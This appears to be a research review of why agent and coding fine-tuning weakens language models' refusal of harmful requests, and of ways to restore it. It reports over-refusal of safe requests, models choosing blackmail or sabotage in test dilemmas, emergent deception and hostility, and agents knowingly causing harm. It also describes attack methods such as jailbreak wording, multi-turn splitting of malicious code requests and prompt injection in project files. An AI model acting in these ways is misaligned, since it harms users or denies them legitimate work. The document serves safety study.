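Zhan and colleagues did this by mixing 12,204 harmful requests into about 79,000 factual questions. On the harmful requests, the agent earned a reward for a safe and helpful answer, a smaller reward for safe queries, and a penalty for unsafe ones. The 7-billion-parameter model almost stopped giving harmful answers, and its accuracy hardly changed. A 3-billion-parameter version improved less and still gave harmful answers to 15% of StrongREJECT requests. The larger model's result may be somewhat inflated, because the same judge model appears to have produced both the training rewards and the test scores. The accuracy tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether the agent began refusing legitimate requests that sound dangerous.

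Plaut found no such improvement in the ToolEmu experiments. Even when trained for safety and helpfulness at once, models that gained in one lost in the other. Plaut scored both on the same tasks, where acting immediately is often both the most helpful choice and the riskiest. A search agent can more easily be both safe and helpful, because the questions it should answer are mostly different from the requests it should decline.

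Safety training done only in chat partly carries over to tool use. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, harmful tool calls became less common but didn't stop in three cases where the model still used tools normally for harmless requests. Anthropic had a related problem with its Claude 4 models. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of their reinforcement learning for harmlessness consisted of conversations without tools. The models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional ethical dilemmas where they could act. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, not to damage from training for other abilities.

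Adding tool descriptions to the existing safety conversations substantially reduced this misconduct, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This suggests that a model may partly learn to behave well in a particular format, and that varying the format helps. Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements from earlier stages survived later reinforcement learning, and that behaviour kept improving during it. The search experiments would lead one to expect the opposite, though Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct in dilemmas and not refusal of harmful requests.

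Models rewarded only for success can learn habits their designers didn't intend, as happened in the ordinary search training that Yang and colleagues studied and in the reward-hacking experiments. Neither rewarded safe behaviour alongside success, so neither can show what happens in frontier training that mixes safety and agent tasks. Zhan and colleagues rewarded both, but only in two small models with a single search tool. To find out whether a frontier model loses refusal when its training includes both kinds of task, a developer would have to compare saved copies from before and after the agent training on the same harmful requests, with tools available and every call counted.

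## Why would harmless training data change refusal?

Besides teaching the intended skill, fine-tuning on harmless data can change how a model begins its replies, how readily it complies, and how it reacts to a particular prompt format. Researchers proposed most of the current explanations for lost refusal in 2024, after experiments on chat models. Later work suggests that several of these explanations are partly right and that none explains all the results, but little of this evidence comes from agents.

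### The first few tokens

Each token of a reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with "I cannot" is likely to continue as a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly relies on this effect, making a few opening words more likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

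Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *h₁* the first token of that answer. The probability of the answer is

*P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)*

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the rest of the answer is still likely once that token is written, anything that gets the model past the first token makes the harmful answer likely again.

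Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues began its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to 42.1%. The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That share fell to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

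If refusal depends on the opening tokens of a response, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning to summarize conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the first five tokens protected, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarized almost as well. But Gemma-1.1-7B lost hardly any safety on the same data even without protection, so this explanation doesn't show why some models lose more safety than others.

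Agent training seems especially likely to overwrite these openings because the recorded replies are actions. Before web training, all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on the web test used by Hahm and colleagues began with "I cannot". After training, the most probable opening tokens for harmful tasks were ones that start an action. The researchers then forced the trained agents to begin each reply with "I can't".

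| Measure | No prefix (%) | "I can't" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmless web tasks completed | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| Risky code requests refused | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Risky code requests completed | 63.4 | 48.1 |
| Harmless household tasks completed | 84.3 | 46.8 |

The web agent stopped doing harm, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as before. The coding agent still carried out nearly half of the risky requests, so opening with a refusal doesn't always keep an agent from going on to do what was asked.

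Hahm and colleagues conclude that information about safety survives agent training. The prefix test is weak evidence for this, because a refusing prefix also works on a base model without safety training. Their measurements of the agents' activations are more convincing. A classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless requests gave high scores to phrases such as "hacking tools", even in tasks the agents then attempted.

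Later studies have qualified the 2024 account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although the study could read them well only after inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model can therefore still recognize harm after the point where it usually refuses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. These findings suggest that shallow refusal results from common training methods, not from a fixed limit of language models.

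### A habit of complying

A model trained only on completed tasks might learn to always do as it is told. If so, the loss of refusal should depend on how many of the examples show compliance, whatever their subject or format.

Small models can pick up such habits from a minority of examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned not to act. Some of the public agent data used to train it contained replies such as "I don't have access to tools", and about 16% of the examples began without a tool call. Before training, the model called a tool on all 400 simple test requests. Afterwards, it answered 374 of them without a call, and in 255 of those answers it denied having the tool it had just received. These refusals had nothing to do with harm, but they show that a pattern in some of the agent data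 can affect most of a model's answers.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can, under some conditions, make it answer harmful requests too.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary questions from Alpaca and Dolly, using either the answers in those datasets or answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers left the model much less harmful than training on the datasets' answers did, and one pass through its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer than before. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, in which any compliant example does damage.

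This experiment doesn't rule out a compliance habit altogether. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes it very little, and we would expect less damage under nearly every explanation. The result does suggest that training on compliant answers is most harmful when they differ from what the model would have given anyway, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding.

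The effect of longer training is unclear. A habit of compliance should grow stronger with practice, and in Fraser and colleagues' main experiments harmfulness either rose or stayed high over five passes through the data. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers became less common after the first two passes in most of their models. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding safety examples to mathematics training generally reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal. This is consistent with a compliance habit, but other causes could also explain it.

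### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Some harmless examples may do more damage than others because they change the model in the same way that harmful examples would. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, introduced this idea and tested it with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that indicates how to adjust the model to make the example's answer more likely. For a small training step on a harmless example *z*, the effect on a harmful example *z′* is roughly

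*decrease in loss on z′ ≈ η × g(z) · g(z′)*

where *g* is the gradient, *η* is the size of the step, and a lower loss means that the model gives the answer a higher probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

He et al. ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful answers rather than refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples. The model answered 66.5% of harmful requests after training on the highest-ranked examples, 13.0% after training on random ones, and 3.8% after training on the lowest-ranked ones. When they ranked examples by the model's internal activations instead, the model answered 71.0% after training on the top 100.

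Many of the most damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems. Rewriting 100 random answers as lists, without changing their content, raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so format alone can matter. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) likewise found that the most damaging examples tended to have long, point-by-point answers.

This evidence overlaps with the first-token account. He and colleagues computed gradients over only the first ten tokens of each answer. They suggest that training on lists may simply replace "I'm sorry, but" with "1." as the model's usual opening.

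In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradients from whole examples instead. They removed the 20% of a public fine-tuning set, Tulu 3, that most resembled unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request to get around refusal.

| Model | All data (%) | Filtered by a judge model (%) | Filtered by gradient (%) |
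|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Removing the examples that a judge model rated least safe made little difference, so the gradients reflect something that isn't obvious from the examples' content. The test measures resistance to an attack, though, not refusal of plain requests. Among the mathematics and coding examples, the filter more often removed ones with failed program runs and simple requests to write a function. Both are common in agent data, but Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown these features to be the cause.

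### Does any fine-tuning weaken refusal?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested data similarity against a simpler possibility, that refusal is so fragile that almost any change to the model disturbs it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and to 76.2% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. When the model was trained instead on the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method ranked as least dangerous, the figure was still 52.7%. With a second ranking method, it was 66.7%. The choice of examples affects how much refusal a model loses, but a model can lose most of it without any especially dangerous examples.

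The training in this experiment was aggressive. A similar run on 100 Alpaca examples also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added parameters, the model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Studies that use different training methods can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same data.

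Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last step, in which the model turns information about harm into a refusal. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, the internal signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliant words grew more. Copying the final layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. A high figure is unsurprising, because hardly any computation remains after the final layer. Repairing the models gave stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples was enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to learn about harm from scratch.

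To explain why general drift affects safety so much, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the first training steps may be unrelated to safety, but that the curvature of the training objective gradually bends later steps towards the parameters that safety depends on. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another existing explanation, "elasticity": pretraining uses so much more data than safety training that further fine-tuning pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

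### The prompt format

Chat models receive requests inside a template, a fixed arrangement of markers and instructions around the user's words. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that the loss of refusal depends partly on the template used in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics in one template, then tested it on 400 harmful requests in either the same template or a different one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for three of the templates.

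| Training template | Tested in plain chat | Tested in Alpaca's format | Tested with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain chat | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca's format | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| With a safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each column, the model is least safe when it was trained in the same template used for the test. Even a safety prompt loses most of its protective effect if it also appears throughout the harmless training data. Safety can also fall in templates that weren't used in training: training in plain chat more than quadrupled harmful answers in Alpaca's format.

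Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. They also found that safety examples in the training data almost eliminated harmful answers to requests that resembled those examples, but didn't protect the model well against harmful requests written like the mathematics problems. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a related result for lists and poems. When the researchers added 50 safety examples to 10,000 harmless ones, only safety examples in the same style as the harmless ones fully preserved safety for both styles.

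If this account holds for agents, web training should weaken refusal most in the web agent's format, and a test in ordinary chat could miss much of the damage. Researchers would have to separate this effect from that of the tools themselves, which lower refusal without any training in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment. Changing the prompt also doesn't fully solve the problem for agents. Hahm and colleagues added safety instructions only after fine-tuning, as Lyu and colleagues suggest, but got more refusals than this by starting the agent's reply with a prefix chosen to increase refusal.

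Refusal isn't wholly tied to format either. Training models to refuse in plain text also reduced harmful tool calls in some of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested. This result is preliminary because they used only one training run per model.

### Emergent misalignment is a different effect

Some training data looks harmless but teaches models to behave badly. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and Nature later published the work as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

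The training set had 6,000 coding examples with security flaws that the user hadn't requested. Secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect therefore depends on the context in which the model supplies the flaws, as well as on the flaws themselves. One of Nature's referees suggested that training reinforces the motives that would have led someone to write such an answer. Another objected that this reading treats the model too much like a person, and suggested that the harmless context may simply override the effect.

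To check whether the insecure-code models had only lost their refusals, Betley and colleagues compared them with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code models, but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models gave such answers more often. If lost refusal caused the misaligned answers, the compliant models should have given the most. The effect also appeared in base models, which have no refusal training to lose, although the researchers framed the questions for those models quite differently.

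The second referee remained unconvinced and argued that because a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal, it isn't surprising that narrow training can remove refusal everywhere. That could explain why a model would help with many kinds of crime, but not why it would express pleasure at human suffering when nobody asked for anything harmful. The referee's doubts about the size of the effect are harder to dismiss, because on a set of questions fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less.

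The data-similarity account may extend to this effect. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of misaligned answers from models already trained on insecure code with the gradients of insecure and secure code. The misaligned answers' gradients were more similar to those of insecure code with a probability of 86.5% for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where 50% is chance.

A coding agent with emergent misalignment might refuse a plain request for malware and still put a flaw in a legitimate program, so a test of refusal could miss the problem.

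### Which explanations fit agents?

For supervised fine-tuning, the first-token account has the most direct support, because Hahm and colleagues observed the change in the opening tokens and could reverse the harmful behaviour on web tasks by restoring a refusal. A compliance habit is also plausible, because their training data contained only tasks to carry out. But the same coding data affected Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini very differently, so the data can't be the whole explanation. General drift could explain the difference if fine-tuning changed the two models by different amounts. Data similarity and prompt format may also contribute, but we can't separate their effects from the others with these results.

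The general accounts fit the reinforcement-learning results less well. The search agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment still opened with a refusal after training, so training hadn't overwritten their first tokens or taught them to comply with everything. The conflict between searching accurately and searching safely better explains why their queries became more harmful.

Two of the accounts still help explain some findings. Yang and colleagues' penalty worked by acting on the few harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, which fits the data-similarity account. Anthropic's finding that adding tool descriptions to safety conversations reduced misconduct fits the prompt-format account. Fraser and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, but their experiment suggests a reason it might disturb refusal less than imitation does: in reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies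 it wrote itself.

To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could start with one model that refuses most harmful agent tasks, so that a drop in refusal would be detectable. They would fine-tune copies of it on the same harmless tasks and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Account tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the first tokens of each reply | First tokens | Most refusals survive |
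| Use the model's own successful runs instead of another model's | Compliance habit | Refusal falls just as much |
| Remove the examples closest to harmful ones | Data similarity | More refusals survive than after a random removal |
| Test in an agent format absent from training | Prompt format | Refusal falls less than in the training format |

If refusal fell by about the same amount in every copy that had moved equally far from the original model, general drift would be the better explanation. Each copy should also be tested on harmless versions of the harmful tasks, to catch any method that preserves refusal only by making the agent reject ordinary work, as "I can't" did. Training on the same tasks with reinforcement learning would then show whether refusal changes because of the tasks or because of how the model learns them.

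## Do coding models refuse harmful requests less than general models?

Some coding models refuse fewer harmful requests than general models of similar size, but others refuse more. A developer's safety training seems to matter at least as much as whether the model specializes in code. But very few studies compare models that differ only in specialization, so the effect of coding training itself is uncertain.

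### Two verdicts on Code Llama

In 2023 Meta released Code Llama, a family of coding models built from its general Llama 2 base models. Meta trained most sizes on another 500 billion tokens, about 85% of them code, and then trained the conversational versions on about 5 billion more. This last stage reused instruction data from Llama 2, including safety examples, and added prompts about risks specific to code. Meta therefore intended the coding models to keep Llama 2's safety behaviour.

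Meta's own tests suggested this had worked. Employees, some of them experts in security and malware, wrote prompts meant to extract malicious code, and Meta compared Code Llama's answers with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Llama 2's safety reward model, which rates how safe an answer is, tended to score Code Llama's answers as safer. In the same exercises, Code Llama refused to write ransomware but complied with a request for a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory, a task that also has innocent uses.

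In December 2023, however, another Meta team found that Code Llama models complied with requests for help with cyberattacks more often than Llama 2 models did. Their paper, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2023), tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families on 1,000 such requests. Average compliance across all seven models was 52% or 53% (the paper gives both figures).

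Both results can be true, because Code Llama could be safer than ChatGPT and less safe than Llama 2. A later ranking of 70 models makes this plausible. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 13B Chat had the fifth-lowest share of harmful answers about software, while five versions of GPT-3.5 ranked between 26th and 54th.

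The two Meta teams also measured different things. The reward model rated the safety of each answer. It may have favoured Code Llama, because Meta had used a reward model to select many of the answers in Code Llama's training data. Bhatt and colleagues counted a response as compliant only if the model didn't refuse and the answer would help an attacker. A Llama 2 model described how each answer would affect an attack, and a Code Llama model made the final judgment. The team checked 465 responses by hand and found that 94% of those flagged as helpful were helpful, but that the procedure missed 16% of the helpful ones.

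This measure is a harmful completion rate, so a coding model could score higher than a general one while refusing just as often. Bhatt and colleagues suggest greater coding ability and less safety training as possible reasons for Code Llama's higher compliance, but their compliance figures can't separate the two.

Their findings on ambiguous requests are also inconsistent. They state that models resist better when a request could have an innocent purpose, but their detailed results show the opposite. Models complied least with requests to hide on a compromised computer or run code on it, and more readily with requests to find machines on a network. The detailed results are easier to believe, since administrators routinely scan networks and a request to do so could well be innocent.

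### Coding models among seventy

Al-Kaswan and colleagues came closer to measuring willingness alone. They wrote 509 prompts about copyright infringement, malware, and other unfair or dangerous uses of software, and sorted the responses into four kinds:

- Refusal. The model declines or says it can't answer.
- Harmless response. The model declines the harmful part but offers safe information.
- Warning. The model answers the harmful request and adds a caution.
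- Answer. The model complies without any caution.

A response with a warning is still labelled harmful, because the user can ignore the warning. Broken malware gets the same label as working malware, so a skilled model doesn't score worse just for being skilled. A classifier trained on hand-labelled responses assigned the labels, and its agreement with the human labels was good but not perfect.

Only three of the 70 models were coding models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that these don't stand out from the rest, and three models are too few to support a much stronger claim. Their ranking still allows a rough comparison with general models from the same companies. Rank 1 is the model with the smallest share of harmful answers given without a warning.

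| Company | Coding model | Rank | General models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Coder | 20 | DeepSeek Chat | 18 |
| Google | PaLM 2 Codechat | 49 | PaLM 2 Chat (two versions) | 56 and 70 |
| Mistral | Codestral Mamba | 62 | Seven models | 23 to 55 |

DeepSeek's two models performed about the same, Google's coding model did better than its general counterparts, and Mistral's did worse. Google's result may not reflect the model itself, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues noticed that something outside PaLM 2 Codechat seemed to cut off harmful output and replace it with an apology. They counted those responses as harmless.

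Removing refusals from the training data had a clearer effect than specializing in code. The developers of the Hermes, OpenHermes and Dolphin models fine-tuned existing models to follow instructions without moral objections, in some cases by deleting refusals from the data. Most of these versions gave more harmful answers than the originals, and Hermes models and their relatives took most of the lowest places in the ranking. One exception is Dolphin Llama 3 70B, which ranked eighth, above every official Llama 3 model in the test. It may have answered many harmful requests with a warning, which the ranking doesn't penalize.

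Perplexity's fine-tuned Llama models, by contrast, performed about as well as the originals. But the chat version of one of them ranked 24th, while the version that searches the web ranked 59th. This gap is consistent with other researchers' finding that models refused less when given search tools.

Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.27), which complicates comparisons between coding and general models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that companies able to train very large models can also spend more on safety. If a small coding model gives more harmful answers than a large general one, the difference may come from the developers' budgets rather than from coding training.

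### Qwen against DeepSeek

Coding models from different companies can differ more from each other in how often they refuse than they do from a general model. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MoCHA* with disguised requests for malicious code. Some prompts use jailbreak wording. Others split a task across several turns, for example by asking for code that lists the folders in a user's directory and then for code that deletes directories. The table gives refusal rates on this test and on malicious coding requests from four older public sets.

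| Model | MoCHA (%) | RMCBench (%) | MaliciousGPT (%) | AdvBench (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.5 | 51.2 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 15.8 | 27.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 20.5 | 12.9 | 22.2 | 97.2 | 77.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen coding model refused more often than the general Llama model on all five prompt sets, though the HarmBench set has only about twenty prompts. DeepSeek's coding model refused more often than Llama on three sets and less often on two. A coding model therefore doesn't necessarily refuse less than a general one.

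These results don't show how coding training affected either family, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the general Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek models. Size also had a large effect within a family. The smallest Qwen coding model, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused 8.3% of the disguised requests, while the 14-billion-parameter version refused 49.0%. Splitting the task across turns lowered refusal rates for both coding and general models, by 54 percentage points for the largest Qwen coding model and 45 for GPT-4o.

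A safety reminder in the system prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate from 34.5% to 40.3%, but raised DeepSeek's only from 15.8% to 16.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reminder works better when a model already has some safety training. That would explain the difference, but the same reminder lowered refusal in the general model Llama-3.2-3B, so the pattern isn't reliable. The study measured ordinary coding ability but didn't test harmless requests that resemble malicious ones, so some of Qwen's higher refusal rate could be over-refusal.

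### Asking for malware or asking about it

The same coding model can look safe or unsafe depending on the prompts. Qwen's half-billion-parameter model refused all of the AdvBench coding requests but only 16% of those in RMCBench. Prompts differ in whether they ask for a working program or for information. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that researchers should measure the two kinds of request separately, because malicious code is ready to run, while a person who learns how an attack works must still carry it out. Refusing to explain attacks also withholds knowledge that defenders and students need.

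Five language models first labeled 3,133 prompts from four public sets as requests for code or for knowledge, and each prompt was given the majority label. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) extended the collection to 6,675 prompts and replaced all five models. The new models gave the same label as the old ones to 94% of the prompts that appear in both collections. Different models can therefore tell the two kinds of request apart consistently, but this doesn't show that a model's willingness to help depends on which kind it receives.

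The best evidence that coding models refuse less often is a result cited in Young and Moody's review of malicious coding prompts. Thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matched requests for code, and the gap within a single model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. (Young and Moody wrote that the models complied less often with the code requests, but their argument makes sense only if the models refused less often.) The figures come from their own companion study, which was unpublished when they cited it in May 2026 and doesn't appear to have come out since, so nobody else can see which models had the smallest and largest gaps.

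The source of the prompts could explain part of the gap. In the first collection, all 388 released knowledge requests come from AdvBench, a 2023 set that many developers know. Zhou and colleagues' models also refused between 94% and 100% of AdvBench's coding requests. If the companion study compared AdvBench's knowledge requests with code requests from every set, some of the difference would arise because models refuse AdvBench requests more readily. Comparing the two types within AdvBench would avoid this problem, and Young and Moody designed their collection to allow that comparison.

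All thirteen models specialize in code, so even a large gap in how they treat the two types of request wouldn't prove that specialization causes it. General models might have a gap just as large. Young and Moody also argue that coding models should meet a higher standard than general ones because they can produce a working weapon, but this argument now applies to any general model that writes code well.

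The form of a coding request also affects how often models refuse it. According to Young and Moody's review, the eleven models in the original RMCBench study refused 40.4% of requests that described malicious code in words, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code to work on. Coding assistants routinely complete code, so a test that uses only written descriptions may overstate how often they refuse in practice. The review reports the opposite for RedCode, where agents rejected risky instructions less often when they were written in ordinary language than when they were written in code.

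### Coding agents in 2026

Recent tests of coding agents mostly use general models, such as Claude and GPT, inside a coding harness. These tests show how safely current models behave when they do coding work, but they don't compare specialized coding models with general ones.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave 13 models 716 tasks in realistic software projects, each in a sealed environment. They judged what the agent did to the project as well as what it wrote. Even the best model had a harmful violation rate above 54%, and no model completed more than 31.0% of the tasks safely. A model could do well on older refusal tests and still act unsafely in SABER. GPT-5.4, for example, complied with none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and had an unsafe rate of 1.1% on AgentHarm.

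Refusing the user would usually be the wrong response in these tasks, because the user asks for something reasonable and the danger lies elsewhere. Hu and colleagues used three kinds of situation:

- A file in the project contains a prompt injection, perhaps in the script that builds the program, which the agent should ignore.
- The agent can choose between a safe method and a reckless one. To fix a permission error, for example, it could give every user full access to the files. It should choose the narrowest change that works, and ask if every option looks risky.
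- The project contains a warning that changes what the request means. Resetting a database is routine during development but disastrous on a live service. The agent should notice the warning, explain the risk and suggest something safer.

An agent that declined all such tasks would do no harm, but it would also be useless. Refusing safe requests seems to be a problem for some of these models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had near-zero unsafe rates on most of the older tests, but they answered only 32% and 54% of the safe requests in XSTest, the lowest shares of the 13 models.

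*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates caution from incompetence much as AgentHarm does. It pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless task that requires the same work, and counts an agent's result on the risky task only if the agent completed the harmless one. Programs then check for actual damage. For example, if an agent installs a package that secretly sends passwords to an attacker, the visible record might show only a normal installation, so the program checks whether the passwords reached the receiving server.

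Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted and completed 92.0% of their harmless counterparts. Across 51 combinations of models and harnesses, agents that were about equally good at the harmless tasks differed markedly in how often they caused harm, so competence doesn't predict safety, at least among these agents. Some agents explicitly recognized a risk and went ahead anyway.

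Some of the tasks are closer to tests of refusal, because the user asks for a prohibited action or presents it as necessary. The models generally handled these better than tasks where the danger was hidden in files, web results or program output. The choice of harness mattered more for strong models than for weak ones, which did damage in every harness.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap between success and safety on harmless coding tasks. Frontier agents completed more than 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm.

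These percentages don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks to expose unsafe behaviour. Feng and colleagues, for instance, adjusted their tasks until a small model usually behaved unsafely on them while still completing the matching harmless versions.

### How much is due to specialization?

To isolate the effect of coding training, researchers would need a coding model and a general model with the same base and safety training. Code Llama and Llama 2 come closest, since they share a base and much of their safety data. But Llama 2's chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Code Llama's conversational versions learned partly by imitating Llama 2's answers. Bhatt and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate refusal from skill, so it can't show that coding training made Code Llama refuse less.

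Hahm and colleagues' before-and-after experiment is better evidence. After they trained five models on harmless coding tasks, all five refused fewer risky coding requests, with refusal rates falling by 3 to 17 percentage points. Their training data contained no safety examples, whereas Meta included some when training Code Llama. Coding training alone therefore probably lowers refusal somewhat, and developers can offset at least part of the loss by including safety examples. The differences between Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama are weak evidence about the effect of specialization, because each company has its own base models and safety data.

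A useful next step would be to run the same malicious requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them, on Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder at each size. Both families have public weights, and the coding models started from the general ones. This comparison would remove the differences between companies that dominate the current evidence, though it still wouldn't isolate the effect of code because the two families' later instruction training differs.

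## Can specialized training make a model refuse more, and at what cost?

Further training can make an agent refuse more harmful tasks, and in the best results the agent loses little of its ordinary ability. How much it loses depends on the method and partly on chance. Some trained models also refuse more harmless tasks. A few stop using their tools altogether, which makes them look perfectly safe on any test that contains only harmful requests.

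### Adding refusals to the training data

Most agent training data consists of completed tasks, so an obvious way to strengthen refusal is to add tasks the agent should decline. AgentAlign, a 2025 method by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of harmless multi-step tool use. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

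Kang and colleagues used a similar mixture to train a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop using screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Their data had 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks and 460 in which the agent noticed a hazard, such as a phishing page, and still finished the task safely. Only 81 examples, about 3% of the total, were refusals, which covered harmful instructions and tasks with no safe way to finish.

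The table shows results for different training mixtures with the number of training steps held constant. The harm test was again OS-BLIND, in which harmless-looking instructions lead to harm.

| Training data | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Harm avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
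| Ordinary tasks and a larger set of refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary tasks, hazards and refusals | 49.7 | 66.3 |

Training on a few dozen refusals produced most of the safety gain. Kang and colleagues think the model could already refuse but had not learned when to stop from ordinary agent data. Adding more refusals lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about five points and prevented no further harm.

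OS-BLIND also counts accidental failures as avoided harm. These failures can't explain the jump from 6.7% to 67.7%, because the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. But the agent may have refused some tasks it could have finished safely, and the test would count each of those refusals as a success.

The team then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and the share of harm avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Rewarding completion therefore doesn't always undo earlier safety training, at least in a run of this length.

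### Learning from the agent's own failures

Developers can have the agent correct its own mistakes instead of writing refusals themselves. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) run the agent and collect runs in which it did something harmful, failed a legitimate task or refused one. The same model then proposes several corrected versions of each run, and an automatic checker scores them for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid tool use.

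The method discards any correction that scores below a minimum on usefulness, over-refusal or validity, so a blanket refusal of a legitimate task can't become a training example. It also discards a correction if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The model trains on the best remaining corrections, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats.

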